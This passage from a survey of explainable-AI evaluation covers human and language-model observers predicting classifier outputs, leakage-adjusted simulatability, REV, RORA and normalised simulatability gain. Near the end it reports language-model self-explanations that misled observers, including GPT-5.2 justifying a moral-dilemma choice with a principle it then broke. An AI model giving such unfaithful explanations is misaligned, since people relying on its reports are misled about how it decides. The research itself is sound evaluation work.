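An explanation can spoil a forward test by revealing the model's output. Some methods display the model's estimated probability for each class, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test case can read off the output. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some examples and testing people on others, or correct for it afterwards with a metric such as leakage-adjusted simulatability.

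### How the model's accuracy affects the score

Suppose a model sorts photographs into two classes and is right with probability a. A participant knows nothing about the model and gives their own answer every time, which is right with probability h. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

With h = 0.9, agreement is 0.82 for a model with a = 0.9 and 0.58 for one with a = 0.6. A study that reported these numbers as simulation scores would put the first model 24 points ahead, although the participant understood neither model. If people and models also tend to fail on the same photographs, agreement is even higher.

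People do behave much like this participant. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs and asked which of two labels a ResNet-50 had chosen. Without explanations, people predicted the network's answer 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, because people expect the network to choose the label they would choose. It was strongest for categories that people knew well.

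A second group saw heat maps and example images chosen to convey the network's decision. They predicted 79% of its correct answers and 44% of its wrong ones. Because the test contained two wrong answers for every correct one, the overall score rose from 50% to 55%. At the same rates, the score would have fallen from 80% to 75% on a test in which the network was right 90% of the time. The explanations would make no difference to the score if the network were right about 64% of the time. Whether they appear to help or harm therefore depends on how many of the network's mistakes the researchers include in the test.

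### Removing the effect of accuracy

The formula is easier to use in another form:

agreement = ½ + 2(a − ½)(h − ½)

The second term disappears if a is one half, which researchers can arrange by choosing equal numbers of cases that the model gets right and wrong. A participant who ignores the model then scores 50%, however good they are at the task. The term also disappears if h is one half, which researchers can arrange by using a task that people cannot solve unaided.

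Balancing the test does not remove the effect of shared difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' data, the two success rates average 59% without explanations, rather than 50%, probably because people and the network struggled with some of the same images. With explanations the average is 61%, so the improvement on a balanced test would be between two and three points. Since the score without explanations can be above 50%, it is worth testing people before and after they see explanations, or comparing them with a group that sees none, as Colin, Fel and colleagues did with their usefulness score.

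Comparing simulation scores with and without explanations is not enough by itself, because an explanation can raise people's scores by teaching them the task. If it raises their task accuracy h by d, their agreement with a model of accuracy a rises by (2a − 1)d. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an explanation that makes people five points better at recognising lions raises their simulation score by four points, even if they learn nothing about the model. On a balanced test, where the model is right on half the items, this gain is zero.

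Reporting the model's errors separately exposes the same problem. A participant who relies on their own answers scores h on the model's correct answers and 1 − h on its wrong ones, so raising one score lowers the other by the same amount. Yang and colleagues found that carefully chosen example images, compared with random ones, helped people predict the network's correct answers but had no significant effect on how well they predicted its errors. If people had only become better at recognizing the objects, they would have become worse at predicting the errors. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, separately reports how often participants choose the model's class and how often they choose the true one.

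Making models equally accurate on the test cases also helps, but the match has to be close. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) studied text classifiers using examples selected so that every method was 80% to 90% accurate. On a two-class task, a participant with h = 0.9 who ignored the models would still agree with them 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the model's accuracy.

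### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined several of these precautions. They used two neural networks. One judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive and was right 81% of the time. The other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right 83% of the time. Thirty-two students with some training in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses about five kinds of explanation:

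- LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum and shows the weights of up to five words or attributes.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always gives the same answer.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different answer.
- Prototype is a classifier that gives each input the class of the most similar stored example, and shows that example.
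- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. Next they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. The inputs were balanced so that the model's answers were correct positive, wrong positive, correct negative and wrong negative in equal numbers. A student who always gave the true label would have scored 50%, and so would one who always answered "positive".

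In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the model's answer and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's answer to the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer. The model's answer stayed the same for half of the edits, so repeating it would have scored 50%. Students could still judge the edited review for themselves, so the comparison between the two rounds is especially important.

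Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the model's output 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census records. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
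| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance, so even these results need replication. The other methods may also have helped, because the margins of error are 8 to 13 points, but the study rules out a large benefit from most of them fairly well.

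Students always did the round with explanations second, and no group did both rounds without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice probably did not help much, since most changes were small, and it would not explain differences between methods.

Explanations can help people predict how the model will respond to an edit. In one example, the model rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME identified "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words. The edit kept both words and replaced the insult with a milder phrase. Among students who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions for this edit rose from three out of six to five out of six. In another example, Anchor explained a positive answer with the single word "bittersweet", which the edit replaced with "teary". Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet"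 is present, so it didn't help students predict that the answer would become negative.

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings on both datasets, although Composite didn't clearly improve students' predictions on either. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. Both ranges include zero, so the data show no clear link between ratings and success, but they don't rule out a modest one. This analysis used only predictions made with explanations, so it doesn't directly measure whether highly rated explanations improved predictions more.

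### The same predictions, presented differently

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) separated legibility from performance more directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, they kept a model's predictions the same and varied only how they presented the model. The model predicted New York apartment prices using a weighted sum of each apartment's attributes.

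Some participants had a model that used two attributes, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's formula and half saw a black box. Everyone could see all eight attributes of each apartment. The main comparison used ten ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000.

The models were therefore equally accurate on these apartments and made the same mistakes. Because the researchers assigned participants at random, people who ignored the model would have come equally close to its predictions in every group, apart from chance. If one group predicts the model better, it must be because of what its members saw. Comparisons between different neural networks cannot isolate this effect, because even networks with equal accuracy make different mistakes, and people may find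 some of those mistakes easier to predict.

The comparison between a visible formula and a black box is the cleanest because both use the same model. The two-attribute and eight-attribute models, by contrast, make the same predictions only for the selected apartments. Participants may also have had opinions about a model that ignored six of the attributes they were shown.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. All except a group that had no model guessed the model's price for each apartment before the price was shown. People who saw the two-attribute formula came closest. Those who saw the eight-attribute formula did worst, even compared with people who saw a black box. A second experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States gave the same results.

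Next, participants saw the model's price and estimated what the apartment had sold for. People with the visible two-attribute formula stayed no closer to the model's price than people with the eight-attribute black box, although in the first experiment they were slightly more confident in their model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On average, the model was more accurate than its users, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

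The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved towards the model's price. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's price and u₂ the final estimate, then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two groups did not differ significantly on this measure either.

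The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overprices because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this price less than people who saw a black box. They could predict the model's prices better, at least when it used two attributes, but were worse at noticing its mistake.

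Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who saw the model's formula corrected its mistake less. The numbers in the formula may have distracted them from the unusual combination of rooms, and those who had correctly guessed the model's high price may have stuck too close to it. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they knew about the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's price. Those who saw the formula still corrected the mistake less, so sticking to an earlier guess cannot be the whole explanation. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

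These experiments used only one very simple kind of model and participants who were not property experts. They still provide strong evidence that a model's legibility can change while its performance stays fixed, and that people who predict a model better do not necessarily use it better. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-attribute formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price, even before seeing that price, apparently because they had started to value apartments the same way. When people adopt a model's method, researchers can no longer treat those people's answers as independent of the model.

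### Which simple models people find easiest

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues scored a model's interpretability by how long people took to predict its output. They trained many decision trees and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 95% for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms, where the best trees reached 100%, and 80% for predicting income from census records, where the best reached 83%. Accuracy therefore varied little among the trees people saw.

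Machine learning researchers worked through a series of decision trees, and an algorithm used their response times to choose each new tree. Response times fell over ten rounds. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on one with the fewest different attributes for the census data. Each result comes from a single search with a small group, but together they suggest that no one measure of simplicity works for every dataset.

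The team also simulated developers choosing the wrong measure. The best tree by one measure could rank far lower by another. Computing the right measure on a few inputs often found a better tree than computing the wrong one on a thousand, so testing a few cases on people may be more useful than precisely calculating a convenient proxy.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found a similar dependence on the data with 340 participants. They explained neural networks with either a list of weights or the rules of a decision tree. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes had a roughly linear effect, and rules helped most with mushrooms. People found rules harder to recall and apply once the explanation was gone, and they did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward ones. The wine network was 85.0% accurate and the mushroom network 78.2%, so differences in raw scores between the datasets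 could reflect accuracy instead of understanding. Comparing weights with rules on the same network avoids this problem.

### Tasks people cannot solve unaided

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants used written rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. They had no prior knowledge about these aliens, and each question concerned a different one. The researchers wrote the rules, so there was no trained model whose accuracy could affect the result.

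The analysis covers 367 people. New concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, slowed them down most, by up to about 20 seconds. Longer rules added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference. To the researchers' surprise, people were faster when a combination was written out inside each rule than when it had its own name and definition, even though naming it can shorten the explanation.

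None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. But people generally made more mistakes when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an unfamiliar task to test whether more faithful heat maps are easier to learn from. Two hundred people saw irregular curves and predicted whether a simulated model would put each curve in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short section contained an added peak or valley, but the rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys. A heat map marked the section without showing which class it indicated. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heat map so that only part of it covered that section.

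After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the heat map on the right section | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two groups is too uncertain to show whether a small loss of faithfulness matters. Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when faithfulness fell to 70%, and the further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. A machine score could therefore correctly rank two poor heat maps that are both of little use to people. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants stayed near chance. Of the 23 in that group who predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, only 12 could describe the rule.

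People's sense of whether they understood the model was again a weak indicator of how well they could predict it. In the 70% group, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the model worked, as did 37% in the 55% group, although most could barely predict it. With perfect heat maps, 59% agreed.

The task was unfamiliar, so people could not rely on what they already knew, but the simulated model never made a mistake. With a = 1, agreement equals h, so someone who learned to classify the curves would also predict the model's answers. The experiment therefore cannot separate learning the task from learning how the model does it. Baer and colleagues propose that future studies vary the accuracy of the model and of the explanation independently.

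### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

Language models can explain their answers in words, but these explanations may not reflect how the models reached the answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether the explanations are still useful for prediction. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how it would answer a modified question. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

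Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement. It is small enough that chance or practice could explain it.

The kind of modification mattered far more than the explanation. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question changed only a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original. Participants often expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, which works well when the questions are nearly the same. Hase and Bansal had made this strategy no better than chance by having the answer change half the time.

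An earlier study of language models, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), measures precision instead. Participants decide whether an explanation logically implies an answer to a modified question, and precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's. The measure leaves out questions to which the explanation implies no answer, so an explanation can score well by covering few cases. As Hong and Roth note, the study tested people only with explanations. Its precision scores do not show how many of the answers people would have predicted without the explanations.

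In Hong and Roth's experiment, the explanations had a much larger effect on confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then changed their minds because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question.

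## Using language models as the observers

Prediction tests with people are slow. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested written explanations on themselves and needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of their data. With a language model as the observer, researchers can run the same test on every example. They can also train a network to write explanations that improve the language model's predictions, which would be impractical with people.

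Using language models as observers creates problems. An observer that is good at the task can predict many of a model's answers without any explanation, just as people do in the agreement formula from the previous section. Written explanations also tend to reveal the answer, which is called label leakage. If a network labels a photograph "lion" and explains that the animal is a lion, any observer that can read the explanation will name the label correctly.

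### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues used two sets of questions with explanations written by people. CoS-E has commonsense questions with three possible answers. In e-SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. As the observer, they trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to predict the answers of the model under study from the question and the explanation. During training they randomly hid one of the two so that the observer could also predict from either alone.

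For each example i, let aᵢ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer correctly from the question and the explanation together, and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the same for the question alone and kᵢ for the explanation alone. The gain from the explanation is

gᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ

The gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. An explanation counts as leaking if kᵢ = 1. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is then

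LAS₁ = average of gᵢ over the examples with kᵢ = 1

LAS₀ = average of gᵢ over the examples with kᵢ = 0

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Subtracting bᵢ removes what the observer could guess from the question. Weighting the two groups equally stops the leaking examples from dominating the result. As measured with T5, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. Hase and colleagues accept leakage because a good explanation usually reveals the answer, and they want to know what else it contributes.

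Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 0.25, and the other 10 have an average gain of −0.20. The raw gain is (90 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.205, which looks like a clear benefit. The adjusted score is only (0.25 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.025, because the explanations that don't give away the answer mislead the observer.

Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems. Some systems generated the explanation from the question alone, and others generated it to fit a particular answer. Some used a single network to answer and explain, and others used a separate network that took the explanation as input and produced the answer. The scores below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

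| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1% | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Single network, from the question alone | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| Single network, to fit its answer | 99.97% | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3% | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Separate networks, from the question alone | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2% | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
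| Separate networks, one explanation for each possible answer | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5% | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate with explanations from a system whose adjusted score was slightly negative. Unadjusted accuracy would have ranked that system first, ahead of human explanations.

Accuracy can't explain the differences in the systems' adjusted scores. The two systems that wrote explanations to fit an answer got 69.0% and 68.8% of the CoS-E questions right, but their adjusted scores are −1.3 and 10.3. Hase and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy among the four systems.

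They also trained the single-network systems to write explanations that help T5 without leaking. With one training method, the share of leaking explanations on CoS-E fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for the network that explains its own answer, and its score rose from −1.3 to 3.1. Only one of the method's four score changes was statistically significant.

### Weaknesses of the adjustment

When only a few explanations don't leak, each of those few has a large effect on the score. In the example with 100 explanations, a non-leaking one counts nine times as much as a leaking one. Changing the gain of one non-leaking explanation from −1 to 0 would triple the adjusted score, from 0.025 to 0.075. If two of the ten gains are −1 and the rest are 0, this group alone gives the score a standard error of about 0.07. Scores on real data are also uncertain. On another part of e-SNLI, the single network that explains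 its own answer scored 2.7 ± 8.6. Retraining everything from different random starting values also changed one system's score on e-SNLI from −15.8 to −4.7.

Hase and colleagues treated leakage as a yes-or-no property, but when they also sorted the explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage, the scores typically changed by less than one point. Adding levels doesn't solve the problem of deciding what counts as a leak. With three possible answers, an observer that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess right about a third of the time, so some empty explanations count as leaking. An explanation that gives good reasons for an answer also counts as leaking, just like one that merely repeats the answer.

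Subtracting the baseline makes the score depend on the model's performance in a new way. When an explanation leaks, an observer that reads it is nearly always right, so the gain in that group is close to 1 − b, where b is the observer's accuracy from the questions alone. The gain can reach 0.4 if b is 0.6, but only 0.1 if b is 0.9. A skilled observer can usually guess an accurate model's answers more easily, which raises b. The gain can therefore shrink as a model improves, even if its explanations stay equally clear. Simulation scores without a baseline are biased the other way and can rise as the model improves.

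The score also depends on the choice of observer. On e-SNLI, the same human explanations scored 4.3 with T5 and −1.1 ± 2.7 with RoBERTa-Large. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) object to this dependence and propose a test without an observer. Suppose a model accepts that a scene implies "the dog is barking at the girl" and explains that a dog is an animal. The test rewrites the sentence as "the animal is barking at the girl" and asks the model again. If the model no longer agrees, its behaviour contradicts its explanation. This avoids leakage, but it requires explanations that translate neatly into logic. A weak model could also fail because it misunderstands the new sentence, so the test isn't independent of performance either.

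### Checking the observer against people

Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 examples, chosen so that each of T5's outcomes was well represented. They agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked in 468 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Most of the disagreements were over explanations that T5 classified as not leaking. People could name the answer from 87 of these 214 explanations, so by human standards T5 misclassified about two fifths of the group, which determines half of the score.

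The correlation between T5's gain and people's gain on individual examples was only 0.29. In 159 cases, the explanation corrected T5's wrong prediction. It corrected people's predictions in 50 of these cases and made no difference to them in 104, often because they could already answer from the question. People were better at predicting human answers and T5 was better at predicting models' answers, with an average accuracy difference of 12.8 points. A model observer may detect patterns in other models' answers that people don't notice.

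Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations for 200 examples from each dataset on a five-point scale. The ratings had no clear relation to the adjusted scores. In both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

### Scoring the information that an explanation adds

Some later scores compare an explanation with a sentence that says nothing new. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, construct this sentence from the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If y is the answer, r the explanation and v the empty sentence, the score is

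REV = log p(y | r, v) − log p(y | v)

Two separately trained language models supply the probabilities. If the empty sentence gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and adding the explanation raises it to 0.9, REV is log(0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. An explanation that only restates the answer should have a REV of about zero. On a set of commonsense questions, the leakage-adjusted score for such restatements was quite high.

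Chen and colleagues also showed people explanations from four sources for 230 examples and asked how much information the explanations added. REV ranked the sources in the same order as people did, but the leakage-adjusted score swapped the last two.

Models with different accuracy can get similar REV scores. On commonsense questions, GPT-3 was 77% accurate and LaMDA, another large language model, 59%, but their explanations had average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. An explanation for a wrong answer can score high if it supports that answer with relevant information. This is appropriate for a measure of legibility, but REV doesn't test whether the explanation is related to how the model reached its answer.

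*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that REV can still reward leakage. If the empty sentence already reveals the answer, the explanation has little uncertainty left to reduce. The paper proposes a score, computed in three steps, that is meant to ignore the leaking words.

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. Such a model can hardly reason, so these words probably give the answer away.
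2. Have a language model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, and leave the rest of the explanation unchanged.
3. Train an evaluator on the original and rewritten explanations, with a penalty if it does not work equally well on all versions. It then has little reason to use the words that changed.

The RORA score is the resulting increase in the answer's log probability compared with a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The columns below use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

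| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, followed by the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only the answer | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The leakage-adjusted score is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaks, leaving no explanations in the non-leaking group. REV is highest for the explanation that contains only the answer. RORA gives the facts nearly the same score with and without the answer, and gives both kinds of empty explanation a much lower score. Without the protective steps, its evaluator would have scored the answer alone at 0.673 and the facts at 0.121.

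RORA also correlated more strongly with human ratings of individual explanations (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). But the raters judged whether an explanation supported the answer and how much it added, not whether it helped them predict a model. GPT-4's explanations scored highest and those of the much smaller Flan-T5 lowest, both on RORA and with human raters. All the models in this comparison explained answers that Jiang and colleagues had given them, so a good score shows that a model can justify an answer, but not that readers could predict what the model does.

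Any score of this kind depends on whether the observer's guesses are compared with the model's answers or the correct ones. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines the gain in terms of the model's own predictions but uses the correct labels instead, because the model's predictions were often impossible to simulate in its experiments with noisy inputs. Suppose every explanation reveals the model's answer and the observer always follows it. The observer then gets the correct label as often as the model does. If the observer would be right 70% of the time without the explanations, the gain is 5 points for a model with 75% accuracy and 25 points for one with 95%. The explanations are equally clear in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the models' accuracy.

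### Asking about a different question

Another way to avoid leakage is to give the observer an explanation of one answer and test the observer on a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives an example in which GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers that it isn't. Knowing the first answer is not enough to predict the second, and in this case the explanation leads the reader to the wrong prediction.

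The study measures generality as well as precision, which the previous section described. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity among the new questions that an explanation allows an observer to answer. A rule about all meat covers more varied questions than one about pork, so it is more general. Precision was unrelated to generality. It was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.02.

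The study used people as observers for StrategyQA and GPT-4 as the observer for a task in which a model chooses the better of two replies. To justify using GPT-4, it measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.34 between GPT-3 and a person. On the second task, the values were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.06, in the same order. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though agreement on the second task was low. The observers only had to say what an explanation implied, so their agreement does not guarantee that GPT-4 and people would benefit equally from the explanation when predicting what a model will do.

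The models were more accurate on StrategyQA (75.9%) than at choosing replies (66.7%), but their explanations were less precise on StrategyQA (79.8% versus 89.0%). Within each task, GPT-4's explanations were about six percentage points more precise than GPT-3.5's. The study has no baseline without explanations, so GPT-4 may have explained itself better or may have been easier to predict.

### Do language models' explanations help predict them?

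Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add such a baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a much larger study. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions describe a person and ask for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. The second question in a pair usually comes from a real record that differs from the first in one or two attributes, such as age. Using real records avoids the implausible cases that automatic rewriting can produce.

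The observer sees the first question, the model's answer to it, and the second question. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without and once with the model's explanation of its first answer. If A₀ and A₁ are the observer's accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. For GPT-5.2, the average accuracy of five observers rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. That is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or an NSG of 35%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

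The score rose with size among the smallest models but not much beyond that. In the Qwen 3 family, it increased steadily from 11% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 36% for the one with 32 billion. Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28% against 34%). Once a model is moderately capable, making it more capable does not reliably make its explanations more useful for prediction.

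The score depends partly on how consistent a model is. If a model sometimes answers the same question differently, no observer can predict it perfectly, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an ideal observer could reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

An explanation might also help by teaching the observer about heart disease rather than about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

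| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanations were more useful than another model's in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But another model's explanation gave about nine tenths of the benefit, and only two to four points of the gain are clearly specific to the model. The models may use similar criteria, so that one model's explanation is informative about another. The observers may also have learned mostly about the task.

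Explanations helped partly by making observers less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation could have this effect just by making the first answer look more settled. Swapped explanations should do the same, so this is unlikely to explain why a model's own explanations helped more.

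The averages also hide large differences between tasks. NSG was 43% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where some models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. In a closer analysis of ten models, all five observers were wrong in 6% to 15% of each model's cases, even though they had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the observers might have got some of the cases wrong without them.

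### Stronger observers and people

Stronger observers benefited less from the explanations. In the table, the last column is the NSG that follows from the two accuracies.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
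| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The first three gained 11 to 12 percentage points and the last two about five. Mayne and colleagues point out that a strong observer has less left to learn, but the normalised score already adjusts for that and is still about ten points lower for the two strongest observers. These two answered far fewer questions than the others, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, an NSG is only meaningful together with the observer that produced it. The ranking of the 18 models was more stable across the five observers, with a concordance of 0.75 (1 is complete agreement).

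The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In a variant where observers without an explanation also didn't see the model's first answer, the smallest Qwen model went from the lowest NSG in its family to the highest. This model gave the same answer to almost every question, so observers learned a lot from seeing one answer, regardless of the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues did not test people, but Hong and Roth used people, a weaker language model and a stronger one as observers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger model's by about 15. As the previous section described, people predicted only GPT-4 and gained just two points, an NSG of about 5%.

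Some of the model observers' gain may come from how their answers were scored. The observers could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If unanswered questions count as wrong, an explanation can raise the score just by making the observer more willing to answer.

On the questions that people also answered, the model observer made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. A coin flip would match half the time. Earlier evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people was about what an explanation implies, and it does not carry over to this test. The large gains for model observers are therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would help people.
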